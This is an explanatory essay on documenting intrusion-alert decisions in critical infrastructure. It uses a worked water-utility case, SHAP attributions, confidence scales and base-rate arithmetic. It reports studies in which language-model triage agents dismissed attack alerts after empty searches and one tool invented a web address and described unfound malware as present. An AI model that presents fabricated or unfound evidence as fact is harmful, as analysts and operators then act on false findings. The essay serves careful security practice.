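# How Automated Intrusion Alerts Should Be Recorded, Approved, Corrected and Reversed in Critical Infrastructure

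## From an intrusion alert to an operator's decision

An intrusion detector is software that watches network traffic or machines and raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. An alert is unconfirmed until someone checks it, since plenty of ordinary work resembles an intrusion. After each alert, someone has to decide whether to block the activity, isolate the machine behind it, or wait for more information.

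Offices have faced this choice for decades. It is harder in critical infrastructure, the power, water, transport and health services that a population depends on, because the networks there also run physical equipment. The computers and controllers that run this equipment are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. A security response that disconnects one of them can stop a pump or a turbine, but a response that comes too late can leave an intruder in control of that equipment.

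### What a detector takes in and puts out

A network detector works on a copy of the traffic. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says this copy usually comes from taps on the cable or mirror ports on a switch, typically where the control network meets the corporate one. The detector misses activity that never crosses a monitored stretch of network. Software on the machines themselves can catch some of that activity by checking logs, running processes and file changes, but it uses memory and processor time that an old device may not have to spare. Both kinds of detector produce a short message, usually with a time, the machines involved, and the name of a rule or a score.

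The simplest way to produce that message is a signature rule, a written description of a known attack pattern. Its alerts can name the software vulnerability that the traffic appears to exploit, as Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov note in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026). However, a rule cannot detect an attack that nobody has yet described. It can also correctly match activity that turns out to be authorised, which is called a benign true positive.

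An anomaly model learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Because it needs no description of the attack, it may detect new methods, but its alerts are vaguer. A machine-learning detector may report only that traffic to some machine has risen, and the alert that Eilertsen and colleagues devised for their experiment consisted of the words "Suspicious behaviour". In a plant, the model has to learn the normal behaviour of people and the physical process as well as the network traffic. NIST recommends that a newly installed sensor run in a learning mode on the real network before anyone relies on it.

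Language-model agents, the newest of the three kinds, investigate alerts that another detector has already raised. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, treat this screening as a separate task from detection and point out that its quality depends on what the upstream detectors supply. In the workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built, a first query counts the events and lists the most active addresses. One call to a language model then picks further queries and search keywords, a second summarises the results, and a third returns a verdict: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of more investigation. If the case needs more investigation, it goes through the process again, at most once.

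Researchers disagree about how far to trust such verdicts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded office-network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents had to choose their own searches and then dismiss or escalate each alert. The researchers tested five common ways of organising the reasoning, all with the model GPT-4.1, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Many of these errors followed searches that found nothing. One type of agent, which chooses each search based on the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The agents closed alerts after empty searches even though an empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing.

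The same team then built a system in which separate agents propose a decision, challenge it and judge it. An alert can be dismissed only with positive evidence of harmless activity or after a sufficiently complete search. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. That is a large improvement, but the team had used failures on these same alerts to guide the design, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web-server scanning. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports more encouraging results for newer models, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet sorting 96 of 100 alerts correctly. But Tsegai and colleagues observe that this benchmark gives the model a selected recording of the relevant traffic. The two results are compatible if finding the evidence is harder than interpreting it, but the models and data also differ, so the comparison can't establish this. None of these tests used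 a control network. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine government agencies advise almost categorically against letting language models make safety decisions in such networks.

### How a plant differs from an office

Office security is mainly concerned with data. A short outage is tolerable, and restarting a machine is a normal response to trouble. For OT, NIST's guide puts human safety first and protection of the process second. Even momentary downtime may be unacceptable, and staff have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. The guide also treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, a rule with no real counterpart in office security.

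Office components last three to five years, while plant equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. Much of it therefore runs operating systems that their makers no longer repair, and some of it lacks error logging or password protection. It may not have enough memory for security software, and the supplier may withdraw support if the owner installs any. Plant staff often share login accounts, so the account listed in an alert may not identify a person. Many sites are remote and unstaffed, so staff may have to drive a long way before they can switch to manual operation.

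A security team can reverse most containment in an office by re-enabling an account or reconnecting a cable. At a water treatment works, reconnecting a controller restores the network link, but it does not repair a pump that ran dry while the controller was disconnected or recover water that has already left the site.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a water utility's intrusion detector flags an engineering workstation that is writing new logic to a pump controller at 02:14 on a Sunday. A search finds no work order for the change.

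This kind of pump controller is a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off according to a stored program. Engineers load that program from a computer called the engineering workstation. The workstation is therefore doing its normal job, but at an unusual hour and without the expected paperwork.

Neither settles much. NIST recommends software that schedules, authorises and records maintenance, partly because the resulting trail helps staff to interpret events like this one. But the trail contains only what people have entered. An engineer called out to a failing pump may fix it first and file the paperwork later, and an intruder with a stolen login could produce the same traffic. An analyst who finds no work order may therefore conclude too quickly that something is wrong. The agents in the study by Tsegai and colleagues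 also read too much into empty searches, but they drew the opposite conclusion, that nothing was wrong.

### Who decides what

The detector normally only raises the alert. Some products, usually called intrusion prevention systems (LIMSWiki, *Intrusion detection system*), can also respond by themselves. If the utility had bought one and switched on automatic response, the writing might have stopped at 02:14 without anyone deciding to stop it.

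Otherwise the alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that receive and handle an organisation's alerts. An analyst, who examines alerts and recommends or takes action, reviews it first. Larger centres divide this work into tiers. Tier 1 closes or escalates alerts, tier 2 investigates those that are escalated, and tier 3 does forensic work and searches for intruders that no alert has revealed. Tier 1 analysts have more power than their rank suggests, because an alert they close may never be reviewed again. They are also under heavy pressure to close alerts. In one centre whose measurements Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

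The analyst can speak only about the water utility's computers. The operator, the person responsible for running the physical process, has to judge whether the pump can safely stop, how much water is in the tank it fills, and whether a technician is standing next to it. At that hour the operator is probably a control-room engineer. NIST's guide calls for OT security staff to help interpret alerts from the control network, because knowing the plant's normal state helps to tell a passing disturbance from an attack. The operator's authority covers the process but usually not the firewall or the user accounts, which belong to IT.

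Containment is any action that limits a suspected attack, and it cuts across that division. NIST notes that a response can range from doing nothing to a full shutdown. For the pump controller, the choices in between include:

- disconnecting the workstation from the network
- blocking all traffic to the controller
- disabling the account that is in use
- running the pump by hand

Disconnecting the workstation prevents further changes to a programmable controller, but the controller keeps running the new logic, even if it is harmful, because the program is stored in the controller's own memory. Blocking all traffic to the controller may also cut off the control room's view of the pump. NIST warns that isolating a system under attack can itself harm the process, and recommends a focused risk assessment before choosing a response.

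The analyst and the operator can disagree without either being careless. The analyst routinely disconnects suspicious machines and sees every minute of delay as time an intruder may use to reach the next controller. The operator has to keep a town supplied and has perhaps seen engineers change pump logic at odd hours before. Each would also have to answer for a different failure.

Written guidance only partly settles who prevails. A critic quoted in Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity to OT* objected that NIST's document mentions many officials but does not single out one to lead, so the role may fall to a security chief trained in computer science. Industrial Cyber's *New NIST SP 800-82r3 document published focusing on expansion in scope* reports that the 2023 edition calls for senior management to name an OT cybersecurity manager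 with the authority to lead the security programme, but leading a programme is different from giving orders during an incident. For incidents, NIST suggests that the response plan include an incident commander, operations leadership, safety personnel, and on-call staff from both OT and IT. Each utility still has to write down whether the commander may overrule the control room, and what happens when one of them does not answer the phone.

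### Two ways to be wrong

The people in this chain can err by letting a real attack continue or by stopping an essential service because of a false alarm. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) gives an example of a response goal, which is to mitigate potential attacks quickly while keeping services running. Even in office networks, these two aims conflict.

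Tsegai and colleagues measure a system's false-negative rate, which is the share of attack alerts it dismisses, and its investigation load, which is the share of all alerts it sends to an analyst. A system that dismissed everything would have a load of zero but would miss every attack. One of the five approaches had the lowest load in the study, 8.5%, but dismissed 54.2% of attack alerts. The redesigned system sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, about 230 in all, and nearly all of these were real attack alerts.

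In that setting a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. In a plant it can do much more harm, but only if someone acts on it by isolating or shutting down equipment. Escalating an alert to a person is therefore a fairly small burden in both settings, at least while the numbers stay manageable. The more serious mistakes are closing a real alert and taking drastic action on a false one. The redesigned system addresses the first by requiring stronger evidence before an alert is dismissed. In OT there is a case for a similar requirement before any action that interrupts the process.

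A needless shutdown is also easier to notice than a missed attack, because customers lose water and managers ask why. A missed attack may stay hidden for as long as the intruder wishes, with the wrongly closed alert sitting among thousands that were closed correctly. An organisation that learns only from the errors it notices will tend to become more reluctant to act, whether or not that is justified.

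### The decision record

Correcting for this requires a record of what people knew and decided at the time. NIST advises organisations to record the details of a response as they carry it out, and to appoint a scribe for communications during an incident. Tsegai and colleagues built a similar record into their software. Agents can add entries to its ledger but never overwrite them, so a revised judgement is kept alongside the one it replaced.

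A decision record is the stored account of one alert, from the reasons for it through approval and action to any reversal. It has seven parts:

1. Rationale: the recorded observations, and the rule or model output, that caused the alert.
2. Information limits: what the detector and the analyst could not see or check when the decision was made.
3. Confidence: how probable a real attack is, and what supports that estimate.
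4. Action boundary: which responses staff may take, on which equipment, when, and with whose approval.
5. Approval: who agreed to the action, at what time, and on what information.
6. Feedback: what the analyst reported afterwards about the alert and the activity behind it.
7. Rollback: how to return the system, the detector or its labels to a known earlier state.

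## Recording why the alert fired and what the detector could not see

A rationale is usable if a second analyst can check the alert from it without repeating the investigation. It begins with raw observations: the packets or log lines that the detector matched, the machines and account involved, and the time of each event. A summary such as "unusual controller activity" can't replace them, because it mixes what the sensor captured with what somebody inferred. The record should give separate times for the event, the alert and the arrival of the matching log, because these may be hours apart. It should also name the clock used for each time, because the clocks on two devices may differ.

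The rationale also needs the name and version of the rule or model, because staff edit rules and retrain models, so the same traffic may raise no alert a month later. The remaining entries are the conditions or measurements that triggered the alert and the harmless explanations the analyst considered, with the outcome of each check.

Some software already produces part of this. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) built a triage system that ends each investigation with a fixed form containing a verdict, a short reason tied to the evidence, and the accounts, addresses and files involved. To close an alert, the system must also choose a category: suspicious but expected activity, a faulty rule, faulty data, or insufficient evidence. Without the last category, the system would have to guess when the evidence was inconclusive. On a measure that combines missed and false calls, where 1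 is perfect, the system scored 0.78 for recognising alerts that needed action and 0.86 for recognising those that did not, but 0.69 for choosing the category. Choosing among four options is harder than choosing between two, so some drop is unsurprising.

### Rule text

A signature rule's condition largely explains why an alert fired. If the condition is "any machine sends a new program to a controller between 20:00 and 06:00", the analyst can test it against the log. Sigma, an open format for detection rules, also has a field where the rule's author can list known harmless causes of an alert.

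A rule's title or label is more likely to mislead than the condition itself, because it usually names the attack the rule's author had in mind, while a match shows only that the pattern occurred. One rule in the data that Tsegai and colleagues used fires on every successful login to a mail server. It labels its alerts "Valid Accounts", the name of a technique in which intruders use real accounts. All 433 of these alerts in the main sample were benign.

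A similar confusion became national news in the United States in December 2016. The government had just published a list of internet addresses it associated with Russian hackers, and Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, searched its computers for signs of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking* reports that the alert fired because an employee checked his Yahoo email and his laptop connected to a listed address. The company said in its first statement, quoted by Rappler, that it had "detected the malware" on one laptop and isolated it. The Washington Post reported that hackers had penetrated the electricity grid.

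The laptop was not connected to the grid systems, and the Post corrected its story as soon as the company published this. The company later reduced its claim to "suspicious Internet traffic". At least 30% of the listed addresses belonged to commonly used sites, including proxy servers and machines run by Amazon and Yahoo. The government's report included a warning that some traffic "may correspond to legitimate activity".

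The record lacked the raw observation. An entry such as "one office laptop contacted a listed address while its user opened Yahoo mail", accompanied by the warning that came with the list, would have justified inspecting the laptop but little else. The inspection was worthwhile. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that investigators found Neutrino, a package of tools that ordinary criminals use to deliver malware, with no apparent link to the Russian operation.

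### Feature attributions

An anomaly model produces a score but has no rule text to explain it, so a separate calculation has to estimate how much each measurement, or feature, contributed. A widely used method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It applies the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and the difference between the event's score and the average score as the winnings.

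Suppose the water utility's model scores events from 0 to 100, raises an alert at 70, and uses only two features, the hour and the type of command. The average score is 10. The expected score is 30 given only that the event happened at 02:14 on a Sunday, and 40 given only that the command writes new logic. Given both facts, the score is 90.

SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages what each contributes. The hour adds 20 points if it comes first (10 to 30) and 50 if it comes second (40 to 90), for an average of 35. The write command adds 30 or 60, for an average of 45. Together they account for the 80 points between 10 and 90. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ features, the contribution of feature $i$ is

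$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With 30 features the sum has more than 500 million terms, so software usually estimates it or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

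Neither the hour nor the write command gets near the threshold of 70 without the other, though an analyst who reads "hour 35, write command 45" may think that either would be fairly suspicious alone. Thirty of the 80 points come only from the combination, and SHAP splits those 30 equally between the two features. The figures also depend on the comparison set. If engineers had calculated the average from planned maintenance nights, when logic changes are routine, the average might have been 60, leaving only 30 points to explain.

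A more basic limit is that SHAP explains a score whether or not the score is right. A model trained on three months of data with no night-time pump repairs will rate a harmless night repair as abnormal, and SHAP will divide that score among the features as precisely as it would a correct one. The record should therefore keep the feature values and the comparison set along with the attributions.

### Language-model narratives

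A language model can draft the account an analyst would otherwise write by hand. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied how analysts use such drafts over 14 months in a large university's SOC. Two doctoral students worked there as tier 1 analysts and built a tool, the Companion, around the routine they had learned. Given a ticket, it searches the logs, checks outside addresses with reputation services, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It runs on a local machine and can read the SOC's systems but not change them. In the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it, and the researchers examined 108 tickets from six of them.

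Analysts reused some or all of the Companion's text in their closing reports on 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on 67% and its recommended action on 69%. The 91% therefore measures how useful the drafts were as text, not how accurate they were. The study had no independent check of whether the verdicts were right, and analysts chose which tickets to bring to the tool.

For the three heaviest users, the researchers estimate a time saving of 30 to 50%. This is fairly weak evidence, because nobody had timed the same work without the Companion, so the comparison relies on what the analysts remembered or felt. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and estimated that they took 15 by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, which is longer than the analyst's estimate of 8 for a routine ticket but within the estimate of 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions,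 so they would understate any saving. All the data come from one university, and a water utility's alerts may be quite different.

The drafts became popular only after the tool began to attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts used it on three tickets in the four weeks before that change, and by the last four weeks it handled 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. The researchers attribute the growth to the screenshots, which is plausible, although use might have grown anyway. When a draft reports a bad reputation score, a screenshot of the reputation service's page lets the analyst check the claim at a glance.

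Screenshots cannot show that a lookup was relevant, though. In one case, a rule fired because a Windows computer contacted a service that reports a machine's public IP address. The alert's reference notes linked to an example of malware that uses the same service. The Companion looked up that example and reported it as if it were on the computer, although it also wrote in its draft that no matching program was found there. In another case, it invented a web address that fitted the pattern in the alert, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

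A narrative can also mislead when every fact in it is true. An agent in the study by Tsegai and colleagues found seven successful mail logins to one account within three minutes and concluded, with 0.95 stated confidence, that a script was using the account for an attack. The alert was benign, since a mail program that keeps reconnecting produces the same pattern. Asking a model to review its own narrative did not help in these tests. One method corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. A separate agent that checked proposed decisions against the evidence reversed 31 of them, all correctly.

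Analysts can also weaken a narrative. On 26 of the 108 university tickets, they deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty. They may well have been right, because 15 of the alerts that the Companion called uncertain and analysts closed as benign involved the same tunnelling service, which students often run on their own devices. The analysts knew this from experience, but the Companion's tools had no access to that knowledge. If analysts delete the doubt without recording the local fact that resolved it, the next reader cannot tell whether the closure was well founded or careless.

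### Which explanations help

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The confidence display showed the AI system's certainty as a bar. The written rationale was two or three sentences long. The counterfactual stated what would have changed the result, for instance that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a threat list. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar first and a rationale on request.

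| Style | Correct decisions | Mean time | Reported workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The hybrid and the counterfactual both scored higher on accuracy than the other two, with no statistically significant difference between the hybrid and the counterfactual. Written rationales were the fastest to use, but some novices accepted them uncritically.

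These results are preliminary, as Rajhans acknowledges. People made only 96 decisions with each style, so the gap between 65% and 82% is about 16 decisions. Every group was given an explanation, so the study can compare the styles with each other but not with a bare alert. The trust score measures how much people trusted the system, not whether it deserved their trust. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

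Still, a counterfactual is easy to add to a decision record, and it shows how much an alert depends on one fact. At Burlington, it would have read, "If this address were not on the list, there would be no alert." Participants became confused when the display ran probabilities, reasons and counterfactuals together, so each should have its own line.

### What process alarms already document

ISA-18.2, an alarm standard for industrial control rooms that the International Society of Automation first published in 2009, requires a plant to justify each alarm individually. An alarm must call for a timely response from the operator. In a review called rationalisation, engineers and operators record each proposed alarm's likely cause, the consequence if nobody acts, the correct response and the time available. The consequence and the time available then determine the alarm's priority.

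For a low-level alarm on the water utility's tank, the cause might be a stopped pump, a burst main or a faulty sensor. The consequence is a loss of pressure in the town, and the response is to start the standby pump. If the tank holds 400 cubic metres above its minimum level and the town draws 80 cubic metres an hour at night, the operator has five hours to respond.

Consequence and time to respond also apply well to an intrusion alert about plant equipment, because they depend mainly on the tank and the pump. If the new logic stops the pump, the operator has the same five hours whoever wrote it. But logic that runs the pump dry could damage it within minutes, so the record should also give the time available under the worst plausible change.

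The cause of an intrusion alert is harder to identify than the cause of a falling tank level, because a tank's level falls for only a handful of reasons, while an intruder may deliberately imitate an engineer. If the level reading passes through the controller that the intruder has changed, the intruder may be able to falsify the reading as well, and the five-hour estimate then needs to be checked at the tank itself.

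The standard's demand for a response is also hard to meet. For many intrusion alerts, the only sensible response is to investigate further, so under a strict reading of ISA-18.2 they would not count as alarms. Under the standard's guidance, about 150 alarms a day is acceptable for one operator and about 300 is the most that person can manage. Wei and colleagues say a whole SOC often receives tens of thousands of alerts a day, far too many to document individually in this way.

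A utility could instead do the review once for each detection rule or model that covers plant equipment, and link every alert to the result. Each decision record would then need only the facts specific to that alert.

### What to record as an information limit

The record should first list the parts of the network that no working sensor covered when the alert fired, including any where a sensor had temporarily failed. Examples are the link between two controllers on the same switch and a laptop's direct connection to a controller.

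Logs may be missing because a device never produces them, or late because it sends them in batches. An analyst who searches at 02:20 for entries that arrive at 03:00 will find nothing, and the result has no value as evidence. The record should give the time of the last delivery and the time to search again.

Encryption hides the content of a connection but usually leaves its endpoints, duration and volume visible. The university's detector could flag the tunnelling service because the destination's name is sent unencrypted at the start of a connection, but it could not read what the students' devices sent afterwards. The same problem can arise when a plant is maintained remotely, because an analyst may know that someone connected to a workstation but not what they did there.

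Asset lists connect a network address to a machine, a place and an owner. At the university, the Companion first had to look up which device held an address at the time, and then who had registered it. On 12 tickets its tools returned nothing useful, and analysts supplied details of the device, the user or the data by hand. A plant may not have updated its list since it last replaced equipment. If the record names a machine without giving the date when someone last confirmed its entry in the list, a reader may look for the wrong machine.

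Maintenance context can settle an alert that network data cannot. Tsegai and colleagues list approved maintenance and change records among the information that could resolve ambiguous events. A false alarm at a small water district shows how much can follow when that context is missing.

On 10 November 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that someone with a Russian internet address had made the district's control system switch on and off until a pump burned out. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) gives the findings of the federal investigation. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, learned of the allegation six days after the state report. It could not confirm an intrusion from the log file it received, so at the utility's request it sent a team to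 interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more logs.

ICS-CERT and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion or stolen credentials, and no malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia. The state report, which was leaked to the press, had relied on "raw, unconfirmed data". The cause of the pump failure was still unknown when the federal team published its findings, thirteen days after the original report.

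Kim Zetter reported in Wired that month that a contractor who worked on the control system had logged in from Russia in June, while on holiday, because the utility had asked for his help. The pump failed in November. A note of the utility's request would have explained the login, and listing the two dates together would have given readers a reason to doubt that the login was connected to the pump's failure.

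A full list of such limits would also help an intruder. Banstola and colleagues withheld the Companion's code and instructions partly because publishing them would reveal where the SOC's coverage ends. The people who decide on an alert need this part of the record, but the utility should restrict who else can open it.

### "Not observed" and "did not happen"

The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested confused a lack of records with a lack of an attack, and dismissed attack alerts far more often when their searches found nothing. Across the five approaches, the agents missed 602 attacks, 211 of them in investigations that found no records at all. For benign alerts, whether searches found records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

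The habit is hard to notice from overall results. Investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones, so a manager who checked them would find that about 82% were right, mainly because most of the alerts were benign. Useful evidence was often available, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five approaches.

A search that returns a result may still give the investigator no new information. In another test on different data, the researchers' redesigned system missed one attack after searching for a web address that appeared only once. The search returned only the original alert, and all three agents that assessed the case accepted this as enough.

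Their software handles part of the problem by storing separate outcomes for searches that found records, searches that ran and found none, and searches that failed to run. An empty result stays on file as an unresolved gap unless it supports a harmless explanation. A human analyst can do the same by writing down what they searched, what period the search covered, when they ran it and whether it worked.

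An empty search is stronger evidence that nothing was there if the search would probably have found it. If the water utility's engineers file a work order in advance for 19 of every 20 night jobs, a missing order is a fairly strong sign that something is wrong, but it is a weak one if they do so for only half. The record should therefore read "no work order in the maintenance system at 02:20" and not "no maintenance was under way".

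### The pump controller's record

For the alert at 02:14, the analyst's rationale might look like this:

| Rationale | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | Sunday 02:14, sensor clock: the engineering workstation wrote new logic to the pump controller, using the shared engineering account. |
| Detector | Anomaly model, version 3.2, trained on traffic from January to March. |
| Evidence | Score 90, threshold 70. The score is not a probability. Hour 35 points, write command 45, against an average of 10. Neither would have raised an alert alone. |
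| Counterfactual | The same command on a weekday morning would have scored 35. |
| Harmless explanations checked | Planned work: no work order in the system at 02:20. Supplier update: none listed for this weekend. Emergency repair: on-call engineer phoned at 02:22, no answer. Still open. |
| Consequence and time | If the pump stops, the tank lasts about five hours at night demand. If the pump runs dry, damage could follow within minutes. |

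The information limits take up slightly more space:

| Information limit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network coverage | No sensor covers the controller's local programming port. |
| New logic | The sensor recognised the write command but did not store the program. Nobody has compared it with the approved version. |
| Logs | The workstation sends its logs hourly. Last delivery 02:00. Search again after 03:00. |
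| Encrypted traffic | A remote-access session to the workstation began at 01:58. The sensor recorded its endpoints and duration but could not read its contents. |
| Identity | Several engineers share the account, so the person is unknown. |
| Asset list | Last confirmed seven months ago. |
| Maintenance | Staff may enter urgent work afterwards. Nobody has measured how often. |
| Tank level | The reading passes through the affected controller. Nobody has checked it at the tank. |

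The program has not been read, and this is probably the most valuable gap to close. An engineer who compares it with the approved copy can find out what the pump will now do, even without knowing who changed it. The engineer must read the program from the controller, because an intruder may also have altered the files on the workstation.

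## What a confidence statement should say

Until an engineer has read the new program, the analyst can only estimate the probability that an intruder changed the pump's logic. A bare "high" or "90" conveys that estimate poorly, because the analyst may mean that the traffic looked very unusual, while the operator may think a break-in is nearly certain.

### Four meanings of one number

Severity is the harm that would follow if the alert were real. For the pump controller, it is high whether or not an attack is likely. Ndichu and colleagues list over-reliance on severity scores among the habits analysts develop when most of their alerts are worthless. An analyst who sorts alerts by severity alone ranks an unlikely disaster as high as a nearly certain one.

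The raw score is the detector's output, 90 out of 100 in this case. It can rank events by how unusual they are, but a score of 90 does not mean that 90% of such events are attacks. A percentage written by a language model is also a raw score until somebody has compared many such percentages with what happened.

A calibrated probability has been shown to match outcomes, so about 20% of alerts given 20% prove real. The record also has to define "real", because suppliers define it differently. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, scores confidence from 0 to 100 as the likelihood that a finding correctly identifies the behaviour its rule looks for. The pump alert could therefore score 100 because the workstation did write new logic, even if an engineer was repairing the pump. A safer entry names the event, such as "someone without authority changed the logic".

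The analyst's confidence in the evidence is a judgement of how well founded the probability is. One estimate of 15% may come from five years of closed cases and another from a guess by two engineers. When confidence is low, one more check could move the estimate a long way, which is a reason for the operator to make the check first if there is time. A strict Bayesian might call the confidence entry redundant, because a probability already expresses all of a person's uncertainty about the event. That is right for a decision that can't wait, since the expected losses depend only on the probability.

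### Verbal and numeric scales

US intelligence agencies learned from experience that they need to explain their confidence language. A paper from the National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 war, among several estimates that left such language unexplained. In 2004 Congress required evaluations of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. Under the current rules, set out in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *ICD 203*, analysts should explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement.

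*ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) lists the percentage ranges for the directive's likelihood terms. Organisations exchange threat information in STIX, a format maintained by the standards body OASIS. *STIX v2.1* (2025) uses the same terms and labels its scale with the directive's number, but gives different ranges.

| Term | ICD 203 | STIX |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 0–9 |
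| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 10–19 |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 20–39 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 40–59 |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–79 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 80–89 |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 90–100 |

An event with a probability of 42% is therefore "unlikely" on one scale and a "roughly even chance" on the other. The words can mislead even where the scales agree. On both, 15% is "very unlikely", which sounds like a reason to close an alert, although a 15% chance that an intruder controls a town's pump is alarming.

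The confidence field in STIX records how confident the creator is that the data are correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Those data may be a claim about a criminal group or a piece of malware, so the number is not necessarily the probability of an attack. STIX has no standard severity field, and users cannot add their own under the name "severity" because OASIS has reserved it.

Many products show words instead of the number, and the conversion loses information. OASIS's table converts 1–29 to "Low", 30–69 to "Medium" and 70–100 to "High". In the other direction, the three words become 15, 50 and 85. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* confirms that one such product, EclecticIQ's own, exports only these converted values. If the water utility entered 2 for one alert and 28 for another, both would be exported as 15.

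Converting between scales can also add a claim that nobody made. On the Admiralty scale, a military system for grading information, a score of 80–100 corresponds to "Confirmed by other sources". An analyst who chooses "High" in one tool, meaning only that the evidence looks strong, may appear in another tool to have found independent confirmation. A participant on an OASIS mailing list (2016) warned of this problem.

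The simplest remedy is to store the original number and its definition beside the converted word. The alert format in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Auto-Generated Documentation* uses the four STIX words, from "None" to "High", but lets users add other scales in custom fields.

### Why most alerts are false

Before considering any alert, an analyst needs to know how common attacks are. This is the base rate, the share of all examined events that are real attacks. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how strongly it limits what an alert can prove. If $I$ is an intrusion and $A$ an alert, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alert is real:

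$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}$$

Axelsson imagined a small computer network that each day logs a million records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector caught all of these and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a detector, even with time to investigate every alert.

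In this invented example, the water utility has the same base rate. Its engineering workstations open 200,000 sessions with controllers a year, four of them malicious. The detector catches 95% of malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 | 199,996 | 200,000 | 0.002% |
| Alerts | 3.8 | 200 | 203.8 | 1.9% |
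| Alerts with no work order | 3.6 | 20 | 23.6 | 15% |

Of about 204 alerts a year, 1.9% are real. Catching all four malicious sessions would raise that share only to 2.0%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth of their current number would raise it to 16%. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) treats Axelsson's result as a structural problem rather than a matter of rule quality. That seems too pessimistic, because rules that rarely flag harmless activity make a large difference, though few may be precise enough to make most alerts real.

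The base rate also makes the absence of an alert reassuring, since only about one in a million sessions that raise no alert is malicious. That still adds up to one missed attack every five years, and a single attack may be enough to cause serious harm.

### Adding the missing work order

The last row of the table adds what the analyst found at 02:20. Suppose the work order is missing in 95% of attacks and in 10% of false alarms. That leaves 3.6 real alerts and 20 false ones, so the probability that the pump alert is real is about 15%.

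Odds give the same answer more quickly. The odds of an attack before the search are 3.8 to 200, or 0.019. A missing order is 9.5 times as common in attacks as in false alarms, so finding no order raises the odds to 9.5 × 0.019, or about 0.18, which is a probability of 15%. A detector with a tenth of the false alarms would raise the probability only slightly more.

But nobody at the utility has measured the 10%. The probability falls to 3.5% if staff file half of their paperwork afterwards, and rises to 27% if they file only 5% of it afterwards. The 10% should also be measured on false alarms that resemble this alert. Emergency repairs probably make up more of the work at night, so an average over all hours would make the missing order look more suspicious than it is.

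The base rate is even less certain. Four malicious sessions a year is a guess, and a small utility may see none for years. If there were one malicious session every two and a half years, the probability after the search would be 1.8%.

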